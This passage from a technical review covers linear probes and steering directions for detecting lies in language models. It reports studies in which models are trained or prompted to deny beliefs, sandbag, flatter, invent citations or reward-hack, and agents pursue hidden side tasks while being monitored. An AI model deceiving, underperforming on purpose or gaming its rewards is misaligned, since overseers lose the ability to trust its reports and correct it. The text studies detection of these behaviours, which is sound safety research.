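2. **Fit the probe.** The researchers divide the scenarios into five folds of eight and choose the layer and the shrinkage by cross-validation inside the training folds. They compute a confidence interval for the AUROC by resampling scenarios. If it includes 0.5, they stop.

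3. **Compare replies to the same prompt.** They refit the probe on differences within prompts, compute the within-prompt AUROC for each held-out scenario, and count how many exceed 0.5. If all 40 scenarios contain both behaviours, at least 26 have to do so for a one-sided test at the 5% level. They also shuffle the labels within each prompt and repeat the whole procedure 199 times. If the real result doesn't exceed 95% of the shuffled ones, the probe may still predict which prompts provoke lies, but the claim about individual replies is over.

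4. **Add the text baselines.** Length, n-grams, input embeddings and sentence embeddings all get the prompt and the same 15 tokens of the reply. The researchers choose the strongest on the training folds, and then combine its score with the probe's. The claim fails if the probe's score adds nothing to the held-out within-prompt AUROC, or if the interval for the gain includes zero. They also try the model's next-token probabilities. If these do as well as the probe, the claim shrinks to a prediction of the next word.

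5. **Run other networks on the same text.** They fit the same probe to a different model of similar size and to an untrained copy of the original. A match by the untrained copy ends the claim. A match by the other model ends any claim about a state specific to the first one, and leaves only the finding that a competent reader could see the lie coming.

6. **Separate the layouts.** They fit the probe on emails and test it on chats from held-out scenarios, then do the reverse. Chance performance in either direction ends the claim, because the probe then depends on the layout.

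7. **Match the replies on remaining differences.** Perhaps the lies tend to use more cheerful words in their first 15 tokens. The researchers pair each lie with an honest reply to the same prompt that contains about as many such words, and score only these pairs. If the AUROC falls to chance and there are enough pairs to have detected an effect, the cheerful words are the simpler explanation and the claim ends.

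## How the classifiers perform on behaviour they were not fitted to

The protocol above tests a probe on new scenarios, but in all of them an assistant reports on a late project. A monitor in real use will also have to classify lies told in other styles and for other reasons. Researchers have studied this kind of transfer mostly for deception and mostly with logistic regression. None of the studies below used Fisher's method, but much of what they found would apply to any linear score.

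### What a new setting can change

Suppose we fit a direction $w$ in setting A and use it in setting B. Let $\delta_B$ be the difference between the class means in B, and $\Sigma_B$ the within-class covariance there. The separation in B is then

$$d'_B=\frac{w\cdot\delta_B}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_B\,w}}.$$

Fisher's method computes $w=\Sigma_A^{-1}\delta_A$ using only data from A. The AUROC in B falls if the mean scores of the two classes move closer together, or if the scores within each class spread out. Adding the same vector to every hidden state in B does neither, so the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold chosen in A may no longer separate the classes well.

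For example, suppose honest answers in A have a mean score of 0 and lies have a mean of 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%.

| Change in setting B | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 95% | 1% |
| Every score falls by 3 | 0.998 | 9% | 0% |
| Standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 | 0.76 | 66% | 28% |
| Gap between the means falls from 4 to 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 1% |

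If a monitor suddenly catches few lies, its AUROC shows whether it needs only a new threshold or has lost most of its signal.

### Apollo Research's probes

Most of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research. They fitted logistic regressions to hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B. One training set used the contrasting honest and deceptive instructions described earlier, and another used role-play. They then tested the probes on deception that the model chose for strategic reasons, such as hiding insider trading. The AUROC was as high as 0.999, which Kumar (2026) quotes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* as the standard example of near-perfect detection. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

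In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% detection rate on the role-play test only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores each response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages across ordinary responses. The code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across those responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses on the role-play test.

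The original threshold must therefore have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. This is slightly surprising, because averages usually vary less than single scores. Perhaps some short responses had very high averages but contributed few tokens to the pool. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, so the probe ranks responses as well as before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that small changes, such as using another layer, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

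### Answering like a pirate

One proposed cause of failure is that a probe relies on surface features of its training data. Kumar tested this by changing the style of the answers. The probes were L2-penalised logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last token of the answer, in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The training data paired 1,000 factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. On held-out examples, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 in all four models.

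Kumar then collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, robotic and sarcastic. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for the 4B, 0.61 for the 12B and 0.49 for the 27B.

Each of these AUROCs compares honest and deceptive answers in the same style, so a constant shift in all the scores can't explain the fall. Either the gap between the classes narrowed or the scores within each class became more spread out. Kumar's explanation is that honest and deceptive answers originally differed slightly in style, that the probes learned this difference, and that an explicit style instruction overrode it. Larger models follow such instructions more faithfully, which would explain why the 27B probe did worst. But the 1B model follows them poorly, and its probe still did worse than the 4B probe.

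To test whether more varied training data would help, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training set and tested on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on those four unseen styles, including the same four from the first experiment:

| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
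| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse of the larger model's probe. But the second experiment also moved that probe from layer 27 to layer 34. In the 27B model, about seven eighths of the improvement appears in the second row, before any styled answers enter the training data. The 4B probe also improved between the first two rows, and Kumar does not explain why. Varied styles raise the AUROC by only about 0.06 in each model.

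Cross-validation on plain data, using the selection procedure recommended earlier, can't identify which layers will work on an unfamiliar style, such as a pirate's. Nearly every layer does well on plain data, and Kumar's 95% interval for the best layer of the 27B model runs from 9 to 61, out of 62. Holding out one style at a time within the training data would give the procedure a basis for choosing between layers.

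Adding the same styles to both classes should work particularly well with Fisher's method, for the same reason as crossing format with behaviour, but Kumar did not test this.

Even the more robust probes may not detect lying. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. Probes separated these examples from honest ones just as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4B model. Kumar therefore thinks the probes most likely detect the instruction to lie, even when the style changes. A text baseline using word frequencies scored only 0.48 to 0.56, but its input can't have included the instruction, which determines the label. The probes' advantage over the baseline may therefore come entirely from the instruction.

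### Other kinds of deception

The direction that detects one kind of lie might simply not be the direction that detects another. Kumar also fitted probes to role-play in which a character deceives, and to examples from MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's answers with its beliefs. Each cell gives the AUROC for the 4B model, then the 27B:

| Fitted to | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
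|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.147 separates the two classes well but scores lies lower than honest answers. This could happen if a surface feature accompanies lies in one dataset and honest answers in the other.

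Kumar concludes that no single direction represents deception, partly because a probe restricted to the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components exceeded 0.90. However, a linear probe on five components still computes its score along a single direction, a weighted sum of the five. The comparison shows only that the classes don't separate best along the direction of greatest variance.

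The transfer results are better evidence. Kumar checked whether they were due to using the wrong layer by refitting each probe at the layer that worked best for the test dataset. In the 27B model, this lowered the average transfer AUROC from 0.602 to 0.574. (The 0.602 is supposed to match the transfer results above, but those average 0.42.) However, Kumar fitted each direction to only one dataset, and a direction fitted to all three might do well on all of them.

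### A direction that mixes several components

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a shared direction within the training data. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to Apollo's role-play dataset, using standardised hidden states from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the response. They then tested it on three of Apollo's other datasets, where the AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 for its written reports about the trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

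Yoo and Skapars expressed the hidden states in the first 100 principal components of the role-play data, then fitted new probes to each of the three test datasets in those coordinates. These probes had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components did contain information that could separate the classes in the test datasets. The role-play probe had evidently combined the components in a way that worked for role-play but not for the test datasets.

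They then searched for a better combination by starting with no components and repeatedly adding the one that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, while still fitting the weights to role-play. Sets of only 8 to 15 components reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on the written reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search needed labelled examples from the new dataset to choose components, so it shows that a transferable combination exists but not how to find it in advance.

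Simple rules for choosing components did not work. Choosing those with the most variance did much worse on both of the harder datasets, and choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using the full hidden states. The variance result matters for Fisher's method because a strong ridge and reduction to a few principal components both favour high-variance directions, whether or not they transfer.

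A language model found some of the useful components without seeing the new data. For each component, it read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. With the 19 top-rated components, the AUROC was 0.881 on the written reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars propose that the original probe relied on surface features of the role-play scenarios, while the transferable components represent the contrast more abstractly.

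The gain on written reports supports this, since the language model chose components by their meaning. The controls were the 19 components with the most variance and the 81 that the language model rejected. A comparison against random sets of 19 components would make the evidence more convincing, because dropping most of the 100 might sometimes help by luck. The gain on sandbagging is small, and all the results come from one model and one training dataset.

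### Instructed and spontaneous lies

An instruction to lie leaves its own trace in the hidden states, which a spontaneous lie lacks. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, and the user asked about the fact. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, it only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, judged whether the reply was deceptive. Luikham fitted logistic regressions at layer 35:

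| Fitted to | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed lying, so a probe that can detect it can also detect instructed lies. The asymmetry may instead reflect a difference in test difficulty, because instructed lies in this dataset are so easy to separate that a somewhat worse direction could still score near 1.

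Neither class in the spontaneous data contains an instruction to lie, so a probe fitted to them can't have learned to detect one. The 0.999 must therefore reflect something else that the two settings share. Their mean-difference directions were also similar over the response tokens, with a cosine of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

The common element could be a conflict between the reply and the context. In both settings the true fact is in the prompt, so a probe could detect that the reply contradicts it without detecting any intention to deceive. This would explain why a probe at the last token of the spontaneous prompts, before there was any reply, had an AUROC of only 0.604. The 0.918 result is evidence against this explanation, because it comes from a probe fitted at the last token of the *instructed* prompts and applied to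 the spontaneous replies. That probe can't have learned to detect a conflict with a reply that the model hadn't written yet. But the figure is somewhat optimistic, because it was the best of several combinations of token positions.

Transfer was much worse when the probe had to classify the type of deception. Probes fitted to instructed replies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but over 99% of honest replies. The overall AUROC is therefore little help in predicting which kinds of deception a monitor will miss.

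### Models trained to hide what they believe

A model might also learn to lie during training, with nothing in the prompt to encourage it. To study this, researchers build "model organisms", models they train to misbehave in a known way. Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors on such models and on models prompted to lie.

The prompted-lie data combined trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt with 64 instructions that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. The study tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. One detector followed Apollo's recipe. Another, the "Did-You-Lie" probe, reads the model's hidden state at its yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. For both, a search on separate data chose among the mean difference, logistic regression and a small neural network, so the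 best probe for a given model isn't necessarily linear.

The other two detectors did not use hidden states. One was a logistic regression on the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 unrelated questions, and the other had GPT-5.5 Pro read the model's written reasoning. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Apollo studied, the Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 0.84. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of the honest answers, it caught about 69% of the lies.

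They then trained 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some believe that the user is female, or male, and deny having any idea. Others deliberately fail mathematics questions in English, invent citations or flatter people who appear to work at Anthropic. Cooney and colleagues refitted the detectors for every organism, so a mismatch between the weights of the original and the retrained model doesn't explain what follows. The table gives medians:

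| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style and Did-You-Lie probes have the same AUROC on the trained lies, but the Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance and the Did-You-Lie probe's is higher. Cooney and colleagues chose thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and a threshold that strict gives a low balanced accuracy even when a probe ranks responses moderately well. If the scores for lies and honest responses are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.54 at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie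 probe would reach 0.65 with a false positive rate of about 13%. Its higher balanced accuracy may therefore come from where its threshold fell on the new data rather than from better detection.

These lies may have been hard to detect because of the training or because of the kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen 3.5 27B to hide its belief about the user's gender, without training it to. The Apollo-style probe again did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68, so denying knowledge of something seems to differ from misstating a fact. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the prompted version, which suggests that the training made the lies hard for this probe to detect.

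### Whether the model believed otherwise

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. If training taught a model to deny its habits by reflex, or to believe its own denials, a probe that detects no lie may be correct. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. For three of the seven, the original researchers had checked only the models' behaviour.

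Their own organisms write out the hidden belief in their reasoning before denying it in the reply, and the researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, the researchers also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as a French translation in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms acted on their belief about gender in 60% of these cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On new mathematics problems, the organisms trained to underperform reasoned about doing so 94% of the time.

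Since the probes did badly even on these organisms, uncertainty about what the models believed can't fully explain the earlier failures. The check does favour the judge that reads the written reasoning, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, because the test included only responses whose reasoning showed the belief. Establishing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so any test of this kind leaves out lies that the researchers' method can't identify.

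Wrong labels can also limit the score a probe can reach. In one dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers questions about dangerous subjects correctly when they are phrased harmlessly but wrongly when they sound harmful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If all of these labels were wrong, a detector that recognised every real lie would have an AUROC of only 0.765. The checking model surely makes mistakes too, but a mediocre score on such data is weak evidence about the probe's quality.

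### Larger and more varied training data

Most evidence so far concerns probes fitted to one narrow dataset. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that probes in earlier studies stopped improving after a certain amount of one kind of data, but kept improving when new kinds were added. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compares 2,000 linear probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt used in training, more than to the layer or the pooling rule.

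But more varied instruction pairs don't always improve a probe. When Cooney and colleagues refitted the Apollo-style probe to the more varied pairs from that study, its median balanced accuracy over the 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Results for individual models differed, with balanced accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen 3.5 27B.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested varied data on a much larger scale. Their dataset, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know to be false. In most families, the truth is clear from the transcript or is common knowledge, so the same labels work for any competent model. They balanced the classes, controlled for length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74% of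 the labels are wrong.

About three quarters of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer may be true or false, and the assistant may then say yes or no:

| First answer | "Yes, I answered accurately" | "No, I did not" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Honest | False |
| False | False | Honest |

With equal numbers in each cell, neither the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label on its own. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model has already combined them into something like "this reply is false". This applies the crossed design from the previous section to tens of thousands of conversations.

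The question also provides a useful way to score a transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues supply each answer in turn and subtract one probe score from the other. For a linear probe the result is

$$w\cdot h_{\text{No}}-w\cdot h_{\text{Yes}}=w\cdot(h_{\text{No}}-h_{\text{Yes}}),$$

so anything that the topic or style adds equally to both hidden states cancels. The same subtraction would work with a Fisher direction.

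The probes were tested on software agents working through long tasks. Some agents were also instructed to pursue a hidden side task, and after each action the probe classified whether the agent was working on it. The strongest probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' visible actions. In three models, performance on SHADE-Arena improved with the amount of training data, but every training set drew on all 28 families, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

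The classifiers may have a slight advantage over the language models in this comparison, because the agent's hidden states can carry information from its system prompt, which the language models didn't see. However, the negative examples include early steps from agents that had a side task but hadn't started on it, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed just by detecting the instruction.

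They also tested the hidden goals that the probes of Cooney and colleagues had failed to detect. In one test, two model organisms give the same denial of the same goal, but the denial is true for one and a lie for the other. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. No text classifier could do this, because the transcripts have the same structure and the difference is in the models. But this probe was a small transformer that takes hidden states from many tokens and six layers as input. Both the dataset and the probe changed, so the result doesn't show how much the new data would improve a linear classifier.

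Researchers at Anthropic have considered another reason for poor transfer, which is that detectors fitted to lies the model didn't write may learn the wrong features. The success of the FAR.AI probes counts against a strong version of this idea, because most of the models probed had written none of the transcripts used to train their probes.

### Reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tests how well the simplest linear method, a mean-difference direction, transfers to new cases of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. The direction is computed from simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and detect cheating missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

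To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that scored highest on it. One describes manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another describes an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. Since neither is a code example, the direction isn't limited to the surface features of code. But both texts are about gaming a measure, so we can't tell from them whether the direction responds to the topic or to the model's own cheating. A harder test would be to score a model that reads a warning against cheating and then solves the task honestly.

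Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three capable open models and three common agent benchmarks. This provides plenty of real positives, which deception studies usually lack, but it can leave few honest runs. When 96% of runs contain cheating, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time, and 1,000 runs include only 40 honest ones for estimating the false positive rate.

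## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe that catches new kinds of cheating may still not detect what causes the model to cheat. For example, a linear classifier can tell from the hidden states whether a prompt ends with a full stop, but the model may give the same reply either way.

A probe can read a signal from the hidden states that the model doesn't use. Let $M$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-odds of answering "True" instead of "False". A small change $\Delta h$ in one hidden state changes $M$ by about $g\cdot\Delta h$, where $g$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to that hidden state. The gradient depends on the weights of the later layers, while a probe's AUROC depends on how hidden states vary from text to text. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC even if its direction is perpendicular to $g$, in which case a small step along that direction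 barely changes $M$.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites an early test of whether a model uses the information that probes find. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed that information and measured how the model's behaviour changed. How well a probe could decode a property did not reliably indicate how much the model needed it.

### Filter and pattern

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) distinguishes a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the measurements change with the signal. A sensor that picks up only noise can have a large weight in the filter, because subtracting its reading removes noise from the other sensors' readings, but its value in the pattern is zero.

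A probe's direction $w$ is a filter. Sadeghi and Becker apply the result of Haufe and colleagues that the corresponding pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_h w$, where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all hidden states, both classes together. Each entry of $\Sigma_h w$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. For the Fisher direction, $\Sigma_h=\Sigma+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$ gives

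$$\Sigma_h\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\delta+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\,(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta)=\big(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\big)\,\delta.$$

The bracket is an ordinary number, which means that the pattern of the Fisher direction is the mean difference.

In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, $\delta=(1,0)$ and the Fisher direction was $(1,-0.8)$. With equally common classes, the total covariance matrix has variances 1.25 and 1 and covariance 0.8. Multiplying this matrix by the Fisher direction gives $(1.25-0.64,\ 0.8-0.8)=(0.61,\ 0)$, so the second coordinate becomes zero.

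Whether the mean difference or the Fisher direction is better for steering depends on $g$. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate, so $g=(1,0)$. A step of length 1 along the mean difference then changes $M$ by 1, and a step of the same length along the Fisher direction changes it by 0.78. If the later layers instead cancel the noise as the probe does, so that $g=(1,-0.8)$, the Fisher direction has the larger effect, 1.28 against 1. Which case applies depends on the model's weights and can't be determined from labelled hidden states alone.

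### Adding, removing and swapping

To steer, a researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ at one or more tokens, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the reply with an unedited one. Since any large enough push changes the reply, the researcher also needs to push along random directions. Giving them the same length isn't a fair comparison, because the later layers respond to some directions far more than to others. Sadeghi and Becker instead match the side effect on unrelated text,

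$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_v(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $N$ is a set of neutral sentences, $p_0$ and $p_v$ are the next-token probabilities without and with the push, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. The strength of each push is set so that $K$ is the same for every direction.

If pushing along $v$ changes the behaviour more than pushing along random directions at the same $K$, then a push along $v$ can produce the behaviour, though the model may normally produce it in some other way. If $v$ does no better than random directions, that is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or tokens, pushed too weakly, or used a filter that has little overlap with $g$.

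Removal tests whether the model needs the variation along a direction. For a unit vector $u$, the edit is

$$h\ \longrightarrow\ h-\big(u\cdot h-m\big)\,u,$$

where $m$ is the average of $u\cdot h$ over many texts. Setting the component to its average is safer than setting it to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. Removal has no strength to adjust, and deleting one random direction out of 4,096 usually does almost nothing. A fairer comparison deletes as many random directions as it takes to reach the same $K$. If the behaviour survives removal, the model didn't need that component at that point, but the same information may lie along another direction, reach the reply through tokens that the researcher didn't edit, or reappear when a later layer recomputes it.

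Swapping uses two prompts with different replies, A and B. The researcher records $u\cdot h$ in both runs, then repeats run A with the value from run B:

$$h_A\ \longrightarrow\ h_A+\big(u\cdot h_B-u\cdot h_A\big)\,u.$$

If the direction carries the difference between the replies, A's reply should become more like B's. The new value comes from a real run, so the edit is less likely than a strong push to create a hidden state unlike any the model normally produces. Swaps along random directions with a matched $K$ again serve as controls, as do swaps between two prompts that lead to the same behaviour. Before interpreting a null result, the researcher should swap the whole hidden state. If that also has no effect, the layer or token was wrong. If the full swap changes the reply but the swap along $u$ doesn't, $u$ alone isn't enough to carry the difference, although it may contribute together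 with other directions.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

Deleting the component along a successful probe doesn't stop other probes from working. In the correlated example, projecting out the Fisher direction $(1,-0.8)$ leaves the direction $(0.8,1)$, which still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.63. Belrose and colleagues (2023) solved this problem with a method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). For a yes-or-no label, their formula becomes

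$$h\ \longrightarrow\ h-\frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all hidden states. LEACE measures the signal with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. The edit changes the gap between the class means from $\delta$ to $\delta-\delta=0$, and by the theorem on equal means, no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess.

Projecting out $\delta$ also makes the means equal, but LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states. In the example, with $\mu=0$, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with $0.8h_2$, its prediction from the second coordinate, and so keeps the noise that the two coordinates share. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to its mean.

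The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and could still use a difference in spread between the classes. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution from which the means and covariances were calculated, and 200 examples represent that distribution poorly in 4,096 dimensions. A researcher should therefore fit a new classifier to edited hidden states and test it on new examples before interpreting what the model does after the edit.

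### Where reading and steering work best

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the same direction is best for both purposes. They used instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied two concepts, truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. For each model and concept, they computed the ridge version of the Fisher direction at 13 values of $\lambda$, from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$, and added the plain mean difference as the end point.

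Each direction's score as a probe was its AUROC on held-out texts. For steering towards truthfulness, the score was how much the push raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the log-odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". All comparisons used the same $K$, measured on 200 neutral sentences.

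In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had a ridge near $\tau$ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with a ridge of 10 to 316 times $\tau$, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. The last two columns of the table give the steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

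| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Ridge for best steering | Effect at $\lambda=\tau$ | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | 316$\tau$ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 100–316$\tau$ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 32$\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 32$\tau$ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 32$\tau$ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
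| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 10–32$\tau$ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The last column comes from a control that used the same texts for the probes and the steering. In the main experiment, these texts differed somewhat. For example, the sentiment probe got the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt had only the first 24 and the added phrase. In the control, the main result still held in all six combinations. It also held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

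Whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference is less settled. For truthfulness, no direction was clearly better in the main experiment. For sentiment, the best intermediate direction, chosen on one half of the held-out data and tested on the other, had a 27 to 56% larger effect than the mean difference. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect when Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, but it is only a default.

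Much of the pattern follows if only the part of a push along $\delta$ affects the behaviour. A direction's effect is then proportional to its cosine with $\delta$ times the strength that $K$ permits. At $\lambda=\tau$ the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the permitted strength was only 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the mean difference. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every combination. The predictions were always too low for Gemma, whose mean difference contains a large component that doesn't affect the behaviour.

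Filters and patterns also transfer between models by different rules. If a matrix $M_{A\to B}$ converts model A's hidden states into approximations of model B's, a steering direction $\delta_A$ becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$. A probe $w_A$ needs the reverse map and becomes $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$, because $w_A\cdot h_A\approx w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}h_B)=(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)\cdot h_B$, leaving out constants. Sadeghi and Becker fitted these maps on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the AUROC above chance that the target model's own probe achieved, while transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. The probes kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons, but part of that lead comes from the AUROC's ceiling. Measured in $d'$, the probes kept 65 to 79% and led in 9 of 12.

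Their experiment on PopQA shows why the comparison with a random direction matters. They pushed each model towards "unknown" along the difference in means between questions it never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. Among questions to which a model gave varying wrong answers, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same $K$ raised them by only 7, 9 and 1. Where a model had answered correctly in another attempt, the push also turned 11, 3 and 3% of wrong answers into correct ones. Random directions did the same for 6, 6 and 9%, so these corrections alone don't show that the push helped the model retrieve a fact.

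The direction's name may also be slightly misleading. The model already abstained on between 68 and 92% of the questions labelled "unknown", so the push may act more on the tendency to abstain than on any representation of ignorance.

### Steering with a shrunken Fisher direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite preference in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*. Their method, DynaSteer, steers a model while it works through mathematics problems. To get labelled examples, they took sentences where the model was uncertain and generated ten continuations from each. They labelled a sentence positive if all ten reached the correct answer and negative if none did, and discarded the rest. They then clustered the examples and computed a Fisher direction with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage for each cluster. They used the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the residual stream.

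On Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the Fisher directions with mean differences lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fisher direction | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 67.7% | 65.9% |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 54.5% | 52.9% |

The differences are small, and the largest amounts to two problems, since AMC23 has 40. They do all point the same way.

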